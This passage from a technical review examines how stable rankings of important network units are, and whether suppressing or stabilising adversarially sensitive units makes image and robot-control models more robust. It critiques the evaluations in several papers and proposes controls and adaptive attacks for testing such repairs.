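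| What changed | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Inputs resampled with replacement | 0.561 |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 |

Two lists of 100 share about 72 members if their overlap is 0.561, and about 88 if it is 0.79. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. However, a new dataset also contains sampling noise, so it should produce at least as much variation as resampling. The datasets may have differed in size or in some other way.

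Changing the method had much larger effects. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with about a billion parameters, some settings produced circuits whose overlap with a typical circuit was only 0.086 on a year-comparison task and 0.071 on the naming task. These figures look worse than they are because the circuits were tiny. An overlap of 0.071 means that circuits of six and nine connections shared one. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs, so neither described it well.

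The size of the input change also matters. When Méloux and colleagues added noise to GPT-2's token embeddings, the selected connections changed with the amount of noise.

### Certified Circuits and its guarantee

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the units that cause instability instead of only measuring it. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability q, ranks the units on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. A unit goes into the circuit if it is selected in more than a share T of the runs, and stays out if it is rejected in more than a share T. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the unit out.

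In the two-unit example, suppose the method can select only one unit, 65% of the 50 images in the dataset are type A, and each run keeps about 20 images. Unit 1 would come first in around 60% of the runs, so with T = 0.95 the method would abstain on both units.

The guarantee covers any r additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − T) / log q, rounded down.

If someone adds r examples, a run deletes all of them with probability qʳ, which leaves its result unchanged. The share of runs that select a unit can therefore change by at most 1 − qʳ. A share that was above T stays above one half as long as qʳ is at least 1.5 − T.

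For images, Anani and colleagues used q = 0.6 and T = 0.95, which gives r = 1. One edit can lower a unit's share from 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, but two could lower it to 0.31. The researchers state that the decision about the unit stays the same after one edit, but they prove only that most runs would still select it. A unit whose share falls to 0.55 no longer passes the 0.95 threshold, so the method would switch from "in" to "abstain", although the guarantee does rule out a switch from "in" to "out".

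For language tasks with 100 prompts each, r ranged from 8 to 59. The largest values came from q = 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per run and none in 37% of runs. What the guarantee means then depends heavily on how the method handles an empty dataset.

The guarantee doesn't cover:

- a shift that replaces more than r examples, or a change in the weights or normalisation statistics
- a different scoring method or different settings
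- errors in the scores themselves, since a method that always makes the same mistake is perfectly stable
- units that matter only on rare inputs, which most runs may reject even if an attacker could exploit them

The results on shifted data come from separate experiments and are not covered by the guarantee. Anani and colleagues found a circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes in a ResNet-101, set all other channels to zero, and tested each circuit on images of its class. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, the full network classified 7% of the images correctly, ordinary circuits 60%, and certified circuits 94%.

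This doesn't show that the circuits recognise objects better. Each circuit was tested only on its own class, so a circuit that named that class for every picture would score 100%. This is a serious concern because certified circuits scored 98% on ImageNet-O, which contains only objects outside the classifier's 1,000 classes. They nearly always named an object that wasn't in the picture.

A more useful test for rankings is whether the method finds the same units again on shifted data. Certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap with their ImageNet versions than ordinary circuits did across the shifts. The exception was ImageNet-O, where overlap varied widely between classes for both methods. Abstaining therefore seems to make the list more stable, although part of the improvement may come from leaving out borderline units, which any cautious threshold would do.

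### A procedure for monitoring a ranking

1. **Save the score of every unit on every input**, along with the date, the type of input, and the version of the weights and normalisation statistics. Resampling saved scores is cheap. Anani and colleagues reduced the time for 1,000 runs from about 1,007 seconds to 2.4 by saving scores for each image.

2. **Bootstrap the ranking.** Draw as many inputs as the dataset contains, with replacement, and rank the units again. Repeat this at least 100 times and report how many of the top k units two resamples share on average. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8, which means about 44 shared units in lists of 50. If several inputs come from the same patient or conversation, resample them together, or the ranking will look more stable than it is.

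3. **Score each subgroup separately.** Keep units that rank high in any important subgroup, even if their overall average is low. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) does something similar for networks that learn one task after another, selecting a separate set of convolutional filters for each task. If the input mix follows a regular cycle, such as day and night, it makes sense to keep a ranking for each part of the cycle.

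4. **Recompute the ranking in time windows** of equal size, and compare windows that are equally far apart. Wilam found that comparing checkpoints at unequal distances made some lists appear to settle when they hadn't. Also keep the scaling method fixed. In Wilam's data, the raw size of the response fell during training for 148 of 169 constructs, while the standardised size rose for 144.

5. **Set a rule for discarding the old ranking before looking at new data.** If the weights have changed, measure again. Otherwise, use the bootstrap to find how much overlap to expect by chance. For example, if 95% of pairs of resamples from the old window share at least 41 of their top 50 units, discard the old ranking when it shares fewer than 41 with the new one in two consecutive windows.

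6. **Check whether the old list still works.** On recent failures, restore the original activations of the old top group, then do the same for the new one. If the old group repairs less than, say, 80% as much of the error, discard it even if the lists overlap well. If the lists overlap poorly but repair the same amount, the network may have several interchangeable groups of units, and it's better to keep both lists.

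## Whether suppressing or stabilising sensitive units makes a network more robust

If the units ranked as most sensitive cause a network's errors, weakening them or holding them steady should make the network more robust. Doing so tests the ranking and, if it works, also repairs the network. Simply removing the units has not worked well.

### Removing and damping units

Suri and Evans set out to improve robustness by pruning, or deleting, units. When they pruned the 20% of units in the last hidden layer whose activations need to change least to flip the class, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. They found no amount of pruning that improved robustness and left a usable classifier, even in adversarially trained networks. Pruning nearly half of the units, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference.

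Suri and Evans suggest that the insensitive units are redundant, but their definition of sensitivity may be enough to explain the result. A unit ranks as insensitive when its weights barely favour one class over another, so deleting it can hardly change the output. The experiment shows that the classifier relies on its sensitive units. Showing that they are unusually important for robustness would also require pruning a random 20% of the units.

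Zhang and colleagues tried a milder intervention on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. In one copy of the network, they took the 10% of channels whose activations changed most under attack and multiplied those activations by a factor β. In a second copy, they did the same to an equal number of less sensitive channels. At β = 0.95, the two copies were about equally accurate on clean images, but the first resisted attacks better. As β fell further, the first copy's accuracy dropped quickly and collapsed at about β = 0.7, while the second could still classify images.

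Damping a sensitive unit can help at first and then do harm. Suppose a network has a cat unit and a dog unit and picks the animal with the higher value. A cat photo gives 5 for cat and 3 for dog, and a dog photo gives 1 for cat and 4 for dog. An attack on the dog photo raises the cat unit to 5, so the network classifies it as a cat. If we multiply the cat unit by β, the network classifies the attacked photo correctly when 5β is below 4, and the cat photo correctly when 5β is above 3. Any β between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore stops the attack and keeps both original photos correctly classified, but below 0.6 the network classifies the cat photo as a dog. If a stronger attack raises the cat unit to 7, β has to be below 0.57 to stop it, so no value works for both the attacked photo and the cat photo.

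The cat unit carries useful information but also makes the network vulnerable. The same is probably true of many of the channels that Zhang and colleagues damped, but their control group makes this hard to confirm. They ranked channels by raw displacement, which favours channels with large activations, and drew the controls from the rest. Multiplying by 0.95 takes 0.5 from an activation of 10 but only 0.005 from an activation of 0.1, so the same β probably changed activations in the sensitive group much more. The attacks were also mild, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and ten PGD steps.

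### Training sensitive units to stay steady

Zhang and colleagues then left the sensitive channels in place and trained them to move less. Their method, sensitive neuron stabilising (SNS), adds a penalty to the adversarial training loss. The penalty is the sum of the displacement scores of the most sensitive 10% of channels in the chosen layers, multiplied by a strength λ. They made the list once, from an ordinary network, and then trained layers 8 to 13 of the VGG-16 with λ = 5. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with a PGD budget of 8/255:

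| Channels in the penalty | Clean images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training alone) | 85.1 | 37.4 |
| Random 10% | 83.5 | 35.5 |
| All | 85.2 | 37.9 |
| Most sensitive 10% | 86.0 | 39.6 |

The comparison with random channels is the most useful because the two networks differ only in which channels the penalty covers. Penalising the sensitive channels instead of random ones gave 4.1 points higher accuracy under attack and 2.5 points higher accuracy on clean images. Updating the list of sensitive channels after every epoch made almost no difference (39.4% accuracy under PGD).

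This is better evidence for the ranking than the damping experiment, but it doesn't fully separate the choice of channels from the strength of the penalty. With the same λ, a penalty on channels that move a lot is stronger than one on channels that barely move. Tuning λ separately for each row would have made the comparison fairer. The gain is also modest, with SNS raising a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD on 200 ImageNet classes from 11.4% to 13.0%.

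Suri and Evans also turned from pruning to training. They wanted to increase the change in activation needed to flip the class, but penalising this quantity directly led to degenerate networks with enormous class scores or tiny weights. Their final penalty has two terms. One discourages large differences between a unit's weight towards the correct class and its weights towards other classes, and the other discourages any unit from contributing a large share of the correct class's lead. Training takes almost no longer than usual because it needs no attacks. (A low penalty doesn't guarantee a better network, though. Doubling all the activations in the last hidden layer and halving its outgoing weights halves both terms without changing any prediction.)

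The penalised network was 92.9% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, against 93.0% for an ordinary network and 78.3% for an adversarially trained one. But it was less robust than the adversarially trained network. When each network faced the stronger of PGD and the 16-unit attack, attacks succeeded 66.9% of the time against the penalised network and 50.7% against the adversarially trained one. PGD alone, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, succeeded slightly less often against the penalised network, but as described earlier, PGD overstated that network's robustness.

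Suri and Evans also found that adversarial examples made for an ordinary network often fooled the penalised one, which is another warning sign. They suspect that the two networks have similar decision boundaries. We would also expect this result if the penalty had partly hidden the gradients that PGD needs. The penalty may still have helped, since the 16-unit attack fooled the ordinary network almost every time.

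### Reweighting channels, and why a defence needs its own attacks

An attack can only give an upper limit on a network's robustness, because a better attack might find errors it missed. Standard attacks are especially likely to miss errors in a network with a new defence, because they were not designed for it. A fair test therefore needs adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defence.

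Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, show how much this can matter. They found that attacks raise the activations of channels that count against the correct class, and that adversarial training only partly prevents this. CIFS (channel-wise importance-based feature selection) adjusts the channels separately for each image:

1. A small extra classifier, called a probe, makes a provisional prediction from a layer's activations.
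2. A backward pass through the probe computes each channel's relevance, which is how much raising that channel would raise the two highest class scores.
3. A softmax turns the relevances into multipliers that add up to 1. Relevances of 2, 0 and −2, for example, become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.
4. The network multiplies each channel by its multiplier and passes the result to the next layer.

Using the top two classes helps when an attack makes the probe rank the wrong class first. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the correct class ranked first for only 46.6% of attacked images but was in the top two for 71.7%. CIFS had 51.2% accuracy under attack when it used the top two classes and 47.2% when it used only the top one.

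Yan and colleagues tested CIFS and an earlier method, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), which also uses extra classifiers to adjust channels. Their adaptive attacks targeted the final prediction, the extra classifiers, or mixtures of the two. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean images | Attack on the final prediction only | Strongest of the attacks tried |
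|---|---|---|---|
| No channel adjustment | 84.56 | 44.72 | 44.72 |
| CAS | 86.73 | 88.24 | 43.22 |
| CIFS | 83.86 | 49.94 | 48.70 |

CAS seems to double the network's robustness under the ordinary attack, but it does slightly worse than no adjustment when the attack targets one of CAS's own modules. The 88.24% accuracy under attack is suspicious because it is higher than the accuracy on clean images, and a working attack doesn't make a classifier more accurate.

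CIFS kept most of its gain under these attacks, but the gain depends on when training stops. Adversarially trained networks often overfit late in training, and these results come from the final epoch. When Yan and colleagues compared the best epochs instead, the ResNet-18 scored 49.76% with CIFS and 49.47% without. A larger network scored 52.03% with CIFS and 54.17% without. CIFS may therefore work mainly by preventing overfitting, as stopping earlier would. Yan and colleagues didn't try random multipliers, so it isn't clear how much the relevance scores contribute.

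The gain was also smaller under two attacks from AutoAttack, a standard testing package. Accuracy rose from 44.0% to 46.2%, a difference of 44 of the 2,000 images tested. With TRADES, another form of adversarial training, CIFS lowered accuracy under PGD from 48.83% to 43.65%.

Few later papers evaluate these methods. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (Yan, 2022) repeats the CIFS results. In *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) report that their method is more robust than CAS and CIFS. They argue that switching off harmful activations discards useful information, so they train one small network to identify these activations and another to correct them. Their argument fits the pruning and damping results, although their evidence comes from comparing CAS and CIFS with their own method. No one seems to have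 independently tested SNS or Suri and Evans's penalty with attacks designed against them.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

The most convincing recent repair addresses a narrow weakness in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP can mistake a dog for a banana if someone writes "banana" on the picture. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) ranked CLIP's attention heads by how much of their attention fell on the writing. They worked down the ranking and switched off each head whose removal improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text, stopping before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one point. They switched off at most 10.1% of the heads.

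Switching off the chosen attention heads in five sizes of CLIP raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points on images from 100 ImageNet classes that contained misleading text, and changed accuracy on images without the text by less than one point. Accuracy also rose by 9 to 31 points on three collections of real photographs that were not used to choose the heads. The method probably works so well because recognising objects rarely requires reading. If a model had to read road signs, switching off the same heads could do serious harm.

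Hufe and colleagues say that adaptive attacks are not feasible because adding text to an image is not differentiable, but an attacker can try many words, fonts and positions without gradients and keep whichever works best. The main experiments also lack a control that applies the same selection procedure to heads in random order. Since the procedure selects only heads whose removal helps, this control would show how much the attention ranking matters.

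Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, tried to protect robot-control models from adversarial patches, which are printed patterns in the camera's view. They found a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active when a patch was visible, and subtracted its contribution from the model's activations. Subtracting it all the time lowered one model's success rate on tasks without a patch from 54.4% to 35.2%, so they added a detector and suppressed the feature only when the detector signalled a patch. The success rate was then 54.6% without a patch, and it rose from 26.0% to 32.4% when a patch appeared ten times per task.

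The other three gains under attack, across two models, ranged from 1.0 to 2.4 points. With 500 trials per setting, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Horiba and colleagues leave unseen attacks to future work. An adaptive attacker could also design a patch that disrupts the robot without triggering the detector.

In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of selected neurons in small image classifiers. They report reducing the success of FGSM attacks by 95.0% in one network and 99.8% in another, with less than a 1% loss of accuracy. But they made the adversarial images before the repair, then used some for the repair and the rest for testing. The result shows that the repaired networks resist attacks made against the original weights, but gives little evidence of whether they would resist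 new attacks made against the repaired weights.

*DeepProv* (2025) raised the accuracy of a digit classifier under PGD from 3.5% to 65.8% by changing selected units in its first layer. It reports that repairs made for one attack often gave partial protection against others, though they were less effective against more complex attacks.

Work on making vision-language models robust to small pixel changes has mostly used methods that don't involve selecting units. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) lists adversarial training, tuning the text prompts, and adjusting inputs or predictions at test time. In language models, Labiosa and colleagues corrected errors caused by typos by restoring clean activations. This requires the clean text, so it can be used to diagnose a failure but not as a defence.

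### Controls for an intervention

- Apply the same intervention to equal numbers of random units from the same layers, and repeat the draw at least 19 times. If the ranking is uninformative, the chosen units have only a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19 random sets.
- Match the units for activation size. Divide each layer's units into groups by their average activation on clean images, and draw the controls from the same groups as the sensitive units. If there are too few large units to match, damp the controls more strongly until both interventions cost the same clean accuracy, then compare robustness.
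- Report clean accuracy and accuracy under attack as shares of all images. Suppose a repair lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 60% and leaves accuracy under attack at 30%. The share of correctly classified images that survive the attack rises from 33% to 50%, even though the network gets no more attacked images right than before.
- Run new attacks on the repaired network, including kinds that played no part in the ranking or the repair. At least one should target the repair itself, for example by evading its detector or by moving units that the repair left alone.
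- When the repair involves training, tune the strength of the penalty separately for the sensitive units and the controls, and use separate validation images to decide when each run stops.
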